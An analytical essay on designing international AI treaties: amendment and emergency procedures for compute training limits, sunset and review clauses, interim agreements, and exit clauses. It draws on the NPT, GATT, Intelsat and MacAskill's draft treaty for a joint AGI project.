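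*Article XIV* of the website's draft requires all parties to accept an amendment to the main text. If the Council recommends the amendment, any party that doesn't reject it within 90 days is counted as accepting it. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar 90-day rule for changes to its annexes, but an objection under that treaty leads to a vote instead of defeating the change. Under *Article XIV*, any country that joined, however small, could block a change to the main text for as long as it liked.

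Definitions and methods are far easier to change, because changing them takes only a majority of the Council members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change a definition. The United States and China would have one vote each, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 draft) proposes an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The Council can amend any part of the agreement by consensus, and the amendment takes effect for everyone at once. Other parties may suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. A technical body under a director-general may change definitions, thresholds and methods, but either the United States or China can veto its decisions.

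| | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the main text | Every party must accept, or none may reject within 90 days | The United States and China agree |
| Changing definitions and methods | Majority of a 15-member Council | Technical body, with a veto for each Council member |
| Emergency changes to training limits | Director-general, for 30 days | Director-general, for 30 days |
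| Keeping an emergency change | Majority of the Council | The United States and China agree |

The paper's design is faster and more realistic about power, but it removes most of the credibility that a fixed purpose is supposed to provide, at least for the other members. After a country gave up its AI chips in return for a ban on superintelligence, Washington and Beijing could exempt themselves from the ban. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure, but that protection disappears if both governments come to want the same exemption.

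The same consensus rule also lets a government whose developers are ahead block a cut to the limit, even if new evidence shows that the limit is too high. The website's draft avoids this deadlock, but the two governments would probably never sign it. A compromise might let them keep their vetoes over ordinary changes but give all members a vote on the few articles that state the treaty's purpose.

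Both drafts provide for review conferences every three years. They present their numbers as guesses, and MIRI says a real agreement might leave such details out of the main text, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves inspection details to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

### Changes approved in advance

Members can sometimes avoid a later vote by agreeing beforehand on how a rule will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, because makers often want to retrain the AI after the devices go on sale. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan still need one.

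Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the agency had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most are narrow systems, and reviewers can still assess their performance. Rost counts none based on generative AI, so the arrangement provides little evidence yet about systems whose abilities surprise their makers. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a modest version of the arrangement, in which the technical body would approve a set of small changes that a developer could make during a training run, and the developer would report each one.

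A treaty can also set a timetable for its own limits. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* of 1987 required consumption of the main chemicals to fall to 50% of its 1986 level from a set date, unless the parties decided otherwise by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. The limit would therefore tighten even if the parties could not agree on what to do.

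A treaty could also lower a training limit on a fixed timetable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell at that rate would be about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Developers could plan for the reductions, and officials would have no discretion that companies could lobby to influence.

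But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A timetable would lower the limit too little in a year like that and too much in a year of slow progress. The cuts also can't continue forever. After ten years the limit would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could perform in about five hours at full speed. The treaty would then have to cover small offices and perhaps people's homes. A timetable could reasonably handle the first few cuts, with a review before the limit reached ordinary computers and an emergency procedure for sudden jumps.

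### Lowering a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP

Suppose an AI treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the paper by Scher and colleagues. This limit is already strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute. Now suppose that tests find dangerous abilities in models trained with only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a member proposes lowering the limit to 10^23.

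The table gives the estimated time from the formal proposal until the new limit applies, based on each treaty's own deadlines or an actual case. The estimates assume that a majority large enough to adopt the change exists from the start. The last column shows how far algorithms would improve in the meantime if the computation needed kept falling threefold each year.

| Procedure | Likely delay | Whom the new limit binds | Algorithmic improvement during the delay |
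|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment, at the pace of Kigali | 33 months | States that ratify | 20-fold |
| Tacit acceptance, as in SOLAS | 24 to 30 months | All except objectors | 9- to 16-fold |
| Annex change, as for chemical weapons, with no objection | 12 to 14 months | All members | 3- to 4-fold |
| The same, at the pace of the nerve agent decisions | 20 months | All members | 6-fold |
| Adjustment, at the pace of the 1995 ozone decision | 14 months | All members | 4-fold |
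| New protocol to a framework convention | Several years | States that ratify | More than 20-fold |
| Either MIRI draft, by emergency order | Days | All members | Almost none |

The Kigali figure includes six months' notice but not the seven years of negotiation that came before. A tenfold cut offsets about 25 months of progress at this rate. With a ratified amendment, the new limit would therefore permit more capable models on the day it took effect than the old limit had permitted on the day of the proposal. Tacit acceptance would roughly break even at best. Adjustments and annex changes would leave the members better protected, but with only about a third of the margin they had voted for. (MIRI's drafts also restrict research into better algorithms, so progress should be slower if those restrictions work.)

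Delay would also give developers a year or more to rush through training runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP before they became illegal. A rush to build ships under old rules only leaves some older ships at sea, but the AI models from such a rush might be exactly the ones the cut was meant to prevent.

This is a strong argument for the emergency procedure in both MIRI drafts. The director-general could lower the limit at once, and the new limit would bind everyone while the Council deliberated. In the website's draft, the Council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting, and a majority could keep the new limit in place. In the November paper, the United States and China would both have to approve the new limit within 30 days. If either refused, the limit would return to 10^24.

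Even an immediate cut leaves two questions open. A run that had already used 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be over the new limit, and the treaty should specify whether it must stop. The cut would also lower the main limit to 10^23, the same as the paper's separate cap on further training of older models, and the technical body would have to decide whether to lower that cap as well.

### Political choices in technical language

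When details are easier to amend, governments are tempted to describe political decisions as details. The dispute over ships' emissions is partly about this. The proposed charge would go into Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution and can be amended by tacit acceptance. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now argue that mandatory contributions fall outside that annex. Some may simply dislike the policy, but their argument has some force, because collecting money for an international fund is a different sort of decision from limiting the sulphur in fuel.

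Moving a compute threshold is political in a similar way, because lowering it hurts countries that are still catching up more than those that already have powerful models. Both MIRI drafts also give technical staff a role in deciding which research counts as dangerous, and the November paper lets them maintain a list of permitted training techniques. Engineers can estimate the risk of each option, but governments should decide how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden.

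Limiting in advance how much the staff can change is a better safeguard than requiring a full vote of the members on every such decision, which would bring back the delays. The treaty might allow the staff to set the training limit anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24, and require a vote to go outside that range. Governments deciding whether to join would then know the strictest limit they could face without their consent. At the historical rate of progress, the range would last about two years before the members had to vote on a new one. (The European Commission can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act.)

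Someone also has to decide whether a proposal really is technical. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the treaty's Council considers the question first, and the full conference decides if anyone objects. In the November paper, the proposed Council controls both amendments and technical changes, so a member that thought the technical body had exceeded its powers could complain only to the two governments that had allowed it to do so.

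An easy procedure can be used to raise a limit as well as lower it, and neither MIRI draft restricts the emergency power to lowering limits. The director-general may change a threshold at once if "inaction poses a security risk", and could argue that a hostile country outside the treaty was racing ahead and that members needed a more capable model to defend themselves. Thirty days would be long enough to do permanent damage, because a model trained in that time would still exist after the limit returned to normal. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Under the November paper, either Council member could veto the change before the run finished, but no single member has a veto in the website's draft.

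The simplest precaution is to allow the easy procedure only for cuts to the limit. But mistaken cuts would then accumulate, because reversing them would require the harder procedure. An emergency cut should therefore lapse unless the members confirm it. Thirty days may be too short, because a government that wanted the old limit back would only have to delay confirmation until the cut lapsed. Six months would give the members time to check the evidence, though it would also delay a developer whose training run turned out to be safe by half a year.

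## Expiry dates, review conferences and interim agreements

An emergency cut that lapses unless members confirm it uses a deadline to force a decision. Whole treaties can do the same. Founders who doubt that their rules will suit the future have three common ways to make their successors look at them again:

- A sunset clause lets a rule or body lapse unless members renew it.
- A review clause keeps a rule in force but obliges members to meet and discuss it.
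- An interim agreement takes effect at once and obliges members to negotiate a definitive one later.

The choice matters most when the members meet and can't agree. Suppose 60% want to keep a training limit, 40% want to scrap it, and any decision needs two-thirds. The limit expires under a sunset clause but stays under a review clause. An interim agreement can work either way, depending on whether the first terms continue after the deadline.

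### When states choose a limited term

Most of the international agreements in a random sample studied by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos had an end date. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones were for a limited term. If credibility comes from making commitments hard to leave, states should instead prefer agreements without an end date.

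Her explanation is that states don't know at first who will gain most. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides its benefits and can then renegotiate. In a made-up example, two countries share gains of 100 a year and hope for 50 each. After a few years they will discover that the agreement gives 80 to one and 20 to the other, but neither knows in advance which share it will get. If each country values a gain at its square root (a simple way to represent dislike of risk), an even chance of 80 or 20 is worth only as much as a certain 45. A promise to restore the even split is therefore worth 5 a year to each, or 50 over ten years. If renegotiating would reduce each country's gains by 20, both should want an agreement that expires. If the uneven split were only 60 to 40, the promise would be worth about 0.5 a year, or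 5 over ten years, and a permanent agreement would be better.

This matches the pattern in Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), where limited terms were more common when states faced more uncertainty or disliked risk more, and less common when such terms were more burdensome. Random variation makes limited terms less attractive. If one country's AI companies pull ahead two years into a treaty, its rivals can't easily tell whether the treaty favours that country or its engineers had a lucky year, so they may learn little by renegotiating so soon.

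Case studies give some support. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) summarises eight, five of which examined whether institutions are more flexible when the future is more uncertain. All five found that they are. But eight cases is a small sample, and flexibility here includes escape clauses as well as expiry dates.

Limited terms may also save negotiating time. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). States may bargain harder over terms they expect to live with forever. But some subjects may be both harder to negotiate and more likely to need permanent rules, which would produce the same correlation.

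Countries can keep cooperating after a short agreement expires. Coffee-exporting and coffee-importing countries made a fixed-term agreement in 1962 and have replaced it several times since.

The example assumes that the country that gets 80 will give up 30 in the new talks because it would otherwise lose the agreement and get nothing. This assumption matters a great deal for AI. If the country could do better alone, it would not give up the 30.

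### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and barred its other members from acquiring them. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union initially proposed a treaty without an end date, as Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation*. America's European allies objected. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind, and Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field that was developing so quickly and unpredictably. The Italian delegate warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

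Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically and let each state leave at the end. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. The compromise was a term of 25 years from 1970, although Germany had wanted five or ten. One historian of the negotiations suggests that the drafters chose 25 because the nuclear age was then about that old.

The clause required a conference in 1995 to decide, by a majority of members, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not choose to end the treaty at once, so this was not a pure sunset clause.

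By 1995 the European allies had dropped their opposition to a permanent treaty, partly because of American security guarantees. The opposition now came from developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement. They feared that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without having to answer for it. Some states favoured a rolling extension, a series of fixed periods. In the "green light" version, each new period would need a vote in favour. In the "red light" version, the treaty would continue unless a majority voted to stop it.

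Indonesia and South Africa proposed a bargain instead, according to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*. The treaty would become permanent, and in return the members would strengthen the five-yearly review conferences and adopt a list of objectives. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The decisions of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference included:

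- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be ready no later than 1996
- immediate talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals
- support for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in a separate resolution that the Arab states had sought.

The conference adopted the package without a vote, after declaring that a majority for indefinite extension existed.

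Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it still hasn't taken effect because several states that must ratify it have not. No treaty bans the production of nuclear weapons material, and the Middle Eastern weapons-free zone does not exist. In 1995, Iran's ambassador described the Non-Proliferation Treaty's renewal as a "conditional" indefinite extension, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. He had a point politically, but the extension decision contained no condition. It only "emphasized" the other decisions, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty would stay in force whether or not the nuclear powers kept their commitments.

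*Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the other members had leverage in 1995 because the nuclear powers strongly wanted the treaty extended. Making the treaty permanent also meant they could not use that leverage again. In 2000 the conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but several nuclear powers disavowed them five years later.

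Four of the six review conferences since then, those of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026, failed to agree on a final document. Those of 2000 and 2010 succeeded, though in 2010 the agreement covered only future action. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, so members were now divided over a promise that had helped to make the treaty permanent. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

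In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on an eight-page text after four weeks at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference in New York, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the American delegation insisted on and Iran refused. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

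The conferences' record before and after 1995 differs too little to show that permanence is to blame for the failures. Of the four conferences before 1995, those of 1980 and 1990 failed and the other two produced final documents, both with reservations or recorded disagreements. Two of the six since then have produced one. The conferences also work by consensus, whereas extending the treaty needed only a majority, so a rolling extension might have survived the quarrels of 2015 and 2026.

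A rolling extension might not have produced more disarmament, either. Countries without nuclear weapons would have had to threaten to let the treaty lapse, and a lapse would have freed their neighbours to build bombs. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the whole agreement came up for renewal. If countries without frontier developers let a training limit expire, they would expose themselves to the race they joined the treaty to prevent. Their threat not to renew would be more believable if the expiry date applied only to the leading states' privileges, such as extra votes or permanent seats, and the training limit stayed in force.

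### A treaty that expired and a conference that never met

The European Coal and Steel Community is a rare case of a major organization ending on schedule. Six countries, including France and West Germany, put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952, with a treaty that ran for fifty years. It expired in July 2002 with little public notice. By then the members had built the European Union, which took over the Community's rules and used its remaining money to fund research.

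The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired after fifty years without harm because a successor was already working. The members of an AI treaty could not count on having one. Fifty years was also far too long for the expiry date to serve as a check on the rules. The members had merged the Community's executive with those of the other European communities by 1967, without waiting for the treaty to end.

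The UN Charter shows how weak a review clause can be. Smaller states at the founding conference in 1945 disliked the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members, and one concession to them was the prospect of a conference to review the Charter. If none had met within ten years, the General Assembly had to put a proposal for one on its agenda. A simple majority there and any seven votes in the Security Council were then enough to call the conference, so no permanent member could veto it.

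The question came up in 1955. The Assembly decided that a conference should meet "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to consider when that would be. The committee kept postponing the decision, and the conference has never met. The clause only required members to consider holding one. Any change the conference proposed would also have needed ratification by all five permanent members, so states that wanted to abolish the veto had little reason to press for a date.

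An AI treaty could avoid the first problem by fixing the date of the conference itself, as both MIRI drafts do. The second is harder to avoid, because a review is unlikely to remove a privilege if its holders can block the change, as the United States and China could under the November paper.

### A provisional agreement that lasted 47 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was meant to be temporary. In 1947, 23 countries agreed to cut tariffs while they finished negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization. They applied the agreement "provisionally" from January 1948. The US Congress never approved the charter, and by the end of 1950 the Truman administration had given up on it. GATT had no expiry date, so it continued until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

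The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was in many ways a success. Its members cut tariffs in eight rounds of negotiations, and their number grew to more than 120. They improvised what the International Trade Organization would have provided had it been created, including a secretariat that formally belonged to the commission preparing for it.

But some of the provisional arrangements did lasting damage. To get started quickly, governments had promised to follow much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed. This let them keep older protectionist laws that broke the new rules. The exemption made sense for a year or two, but it lasted nearly half a century.

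The founders of an interim AI institution might exempt military systems or existing data centres just to get an agreement signed. They should plan ahead in case a permanent agreement never follows. For example, they could give each exemption its own expiry date, so that it ends even if the negotiations fail.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the best example of an institution whose members replaced its interim agreement roughly as planned. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might manage a transition to very advanced AI, recounts its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

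In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it could have built a network alone. Instead, Congress passed a law in 1962 creating a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. The government hoped to win over developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich ones.

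The Americans negotiated with a small group of allies: the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. They kept the talks out of the UN, where they expected delays and demands for one vote per country. The parties signed the interim agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

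Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes in total, with all the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and Forethought reports that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (These two figures don't quite fit together, since a 17% reduction would turn 60.1% into 49.9%. Other histories give a starting share of 61%, which would fall to 50.6%.)

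The United States could therefore block anything and pass routine decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the choice of satellites, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required at least 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of the largest member's, so the Americans needed some European support. If a decision about the first global system was still stuck after sixty days, 8.5 points were enough, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

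The agreement also specified in unusual detail how it would be replaced. The governing committee had to report on definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to call a conference within three months. The new arrangements had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy. The parties would try to bring them into force by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms would continue until the new arrangements took effect, however late that was.

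The committee reported on time and the conference opened in February 1969, but the talks stalled until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Delegates settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. The satellites kept working throughout, and the United States kept its majority.

The new terms ended that majority by capping the American share at 40%, however much of the system the country used. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. Members could now set up regional satellite systems under certain conditions.

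The definitive agreement lasted 28 years. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, followed by fibre-optic cables. Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to lower them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill there. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

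### Why the United States gave up its majority

The US negotiators knew in 1964 that the definitive terms would probably be worse for them. They agreed to renegotiate later to get a quick deal, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The concession seemed small because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Europe could not yet build or launch a rival system, but it probably would in time, which would strengthen its bargaining position with or without a promise. COMSAT News (1969) offered a more neutral explanation, that the technology was developing too quickly for anyone in 1964 to foresee what a lasting agreement would need. Both explanations may be true, since not knowing how the technology would develop also meant not knowing who would gain.

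The early decisions also mattered most. AT&T had been working on satellites that moved across the sky at medium altitude and needed expensive ground stations to track them. The US government wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the equator, which suited both developing countries and its own armed forces. It held a majority of the votes in the first few years, so it could choose the design. By 1973 the network had been built, and reducing the US vote could not undo that choice.

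Finally, the United States still needed its partners. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and they had a say in which radio frequencies satellites could use. If the Americans had insisted on keeping the interim terms, they would have found it harder to get other countries to join and use the system.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) contains MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat. He presents it as a work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, except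 with its permission, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. The draft reserves 10% for all countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

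MacAskill's summary includes the second requirement, but the treaty text does not. Without it, the United States could amend the treaty alone if companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale. Only 78 points would then carry votes, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them.

The whole arrangement would be interim, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. The paper favours interim terms because nobody knows how to design a world government well, and people would do better after more thought and with help from AGI itself. The same argument from ignorance applies to compute thresholds, but the stakes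 here are much higher.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 60.1% of votes, at least 50.5% later | At most 40% of votes | 52% of equity |
| Definitive terms due | 1 January 1970 (a target) | Already definitive | Five years after AGI, or 2045 |
| Who calls the talks | The United States | | Not specified |
| Principles for the new terms | Four, including a say for all parties | | None |
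| If the deadline passes | Interim terms continue | | Not specified |

The draft has only two sentences on its own replacement, far less than Intelsat's agreement had. The deadline also depends on when AGI arrives, which an expert committee would decide if necessary. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A government that wanted to delay the talks could argue for years that AI still fell short of this in some kind of work, though the 2045 date would limit the delay.

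### Would a much stronger member renegotiate?

The obvious objection to MacAskill's plan is that AGI may leave one member so strong that it no longer needs the others. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat because it expected its lead to shrink. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make a similar concession on AI if its dominance grows over time.

Suppose the interim terms are worth 60 a year to the leading state, the definitive terms would be worth 40, and acting alone would be worth 30. After AGI, acting alone might be worth 90. The table shows the state's best choice when the deadline arrives.

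| Value of acting alone | Interim terms continue after the deadline | Interim terms end at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Stall and keep 60 | Sign and get 40 |
| 90 | Leave and get 90 | Leave and get 90 |

In the first row, the outcome depends on what happens if the deadline passes, which the draft leaves open. In the second row, the leader leaves whatever happens at the deadline, so the members would need some way to make leaving less valuable. Several parts of MacAskill's plan are meant to do this.

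Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If it were technically feasible, the project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. The AI's guiding principles should also prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. If these safeguards reduced the value of acting alone from 90 to 30, the leader would be back in the first row. The project would still need a deadline that ended the leader's privileges, because otherwise the leader would stay in the project and stall.

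The safeguards probably would not work for long against a determined government. A data centre needs a model in usable form to run it, and half of the data centres would be on American soil, where soldiers could seize them and disconnect the kill switches. The engineers who built the first model could probably build another. A partner that used its kill switch would also lose the benefits of AGI, so it might hesitate until it was too late. A model that refused to serve one country would be a stronger obstacle, but only if the alignment methods worked and the government could not retrain it.

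The chip-making founders would have another kind of leverage. The United States depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for machines that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands could threaten to cut off the supply. That threat would be strong before AGI but might be weak five years later, once AI systems had helped the United States build its own industry. MacAskill thinks the economy could by then be doubling every year. Five years of such growth would make a leading country's economy 32 times as large.

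A country that expects to grow stronger might welcome new negotiations. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state makes a concession by accepting terms that make an agreement hard to leave, presumably because it could get a better deal later. If the United States expects AGI to increase its lead, its promise to renegotiate is not a concession to its allies. The allies would be postponing the most important bargain until they had the least to offer. The United States' allies in Intelsat benefited from waiting, but allies in an AGI project should try to settle as much as they can at the start.

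They could, for instance, write the later loss of power into the first agreement. The American share might fall to 40% on the deadline unless two-thirds of the other members agreed to something else. The weaker members would then win by default if the talks failed, whereas under Intelsat's rule a failure would have favoured the leader. The clause wouldn't restrain a government ready to break the treaty openly, but one that preferred to stay within the law could no longer keep its majority just by dragging out the talks. The United States might refuse to sign such a clause, but its allies would learn something useful from the refusal.

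The objection also applies to the founders as a group, because even if they treated each other fairly, they might have no reason to share power with everyone else. The draft promises other countries part of the profits and respect for their sovereignty, but it doesn't guarantee them a place in the negotiations over the definitive agreement. Intelsat's founders did promise that the new arrangements would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union.

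### A one-month convention

A companion proposal would hold the main negotiations earlier, before AI had changed the balance of power too much. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks agreed in advance, would judge when an "intelligence explosion" was about to begin, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress enormously. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on AI development and on problems it might cause, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, and threats to democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

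The timing answers part of the objection to MacAskill's draft. At the start of an intelligence explosion, other countries could still threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or steal the leading country's models, so that country would have reasons to compromise. Governments would also take the subject more seriously than they do now, and could use fairly capable AI systems to help them think it through.

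But the promise to pause is time-inconsistent. The United States gives up nothing by making it now. When the pause is due, its developers will be close to an enormous prize and its officials will worry that a rival is cheating. The proposal argues that a government with a lead of well over a month could pause without losing it. That is true if the panel calls the pause at the right time and the lead is as long as officials think. A government with a lead of six weeks might not want to take that risk.

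A month is also very short. The 1995 NPT conference spent almost four weeks on one main question its members had known about for 25 years, and the 2026 conference failed to agree on eight pages in the same time. Intelsat's members took more than two years to settle the text of their definitive agreement. The convention could extend the pause, but each extra week would make it harder for the leader to keep its promise. The convention could therefore succeed only if diplomats arrived with nearly finished drafts, much like the proposals Leicht wants to have ready in advance.

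Members could combine the two plans by using each for different questions. Bargains over votes, profits and the location of data centres depend on who is strong, so members should settle them before AGI arrives. Questions such as how to divide resources in space, or what rights AI systems should have, depend more on knowledge that nobody has yet, so they are better suited to an interim answer and a later deadline.

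## Leaving an agreement, suspending it or relaxing its limits

Members may want to escape a rule long before the date set for new talks. Suppose an AI treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. A member that withdraws is no longer bound by the limit, but everyone else still is. A member that uses an escape clause stays in the treaty and suspends its obligation temporarily, under stated conditions. Members can also relax the limit by raising it for everyone, perhaps because researchers have learned to train larger models safely.

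A treaty needs rules for leaving it, suspending it and relaxing its limits. If it has no way to relax them, a government that thinks the danger has passed can only leave or cheat.

### Why a right to leave can help

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why escape clauses are useful in trade agreements. Governments can't predict how hard their industries will press for protection from imports. A rigid agreement would force a government under heavy pressure to break the rules or leave, and governments that foresee this may never sign. An escape clause lets them raise a tariff for a while and then return to the agreed terms. As with any override, a government that uses the clause must give something up.

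Suppose an AI treaty is worth 8 a year to a government in ordinary years, but in one year in ten there is an emergency and keeping to the treaty's limit would lose it 100. If it can't suspend the limit, membership is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8 a year, so the government stays outside. If it can suspend the limit in an emergency by accepting a loss of 20, membership is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2 a year, so it joins. The other members then get its compliance in nine years out of ten instead of none.

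In an AI agreement, an escape clause is better suited to duties such as reporting deadlines than to the training limit itself, because a model trained during a suspension would still exist after the suspension ended, unlike a temporary tariff.

A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave if all parties consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

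No court can make a great power stay in an agreement, but a good exit clause can give the other members warning and time to respond. An exit right makes a commitment nearly worthless if a member can keep everything it gained by joining and leave faster than the others can react.

### How states have used exit clauses

Finke surveyed the main agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. The table gives their terms. (Finke lists six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

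| Treaty | Duration | Notice required to leave | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, ending the treaty for all | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
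| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
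| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Nobody |

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind before the notice period ended. In 2003 it left, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Three years later it tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty lets a state leave if that state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the other members had no agreed way to reject North Korea's reasons. Many of them still don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States says North Korea is violating the treaty, but North Korea still has its weapons.

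North Korea produced plutonium while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept the plutonium when it left. Its departure didn't destroy the treaty, since no other state has followed it. But an AI treaty should specify what a departing member must give back. Other members could switch off or recover the chips they had supplied, but they couldn't recover the research they had shared.

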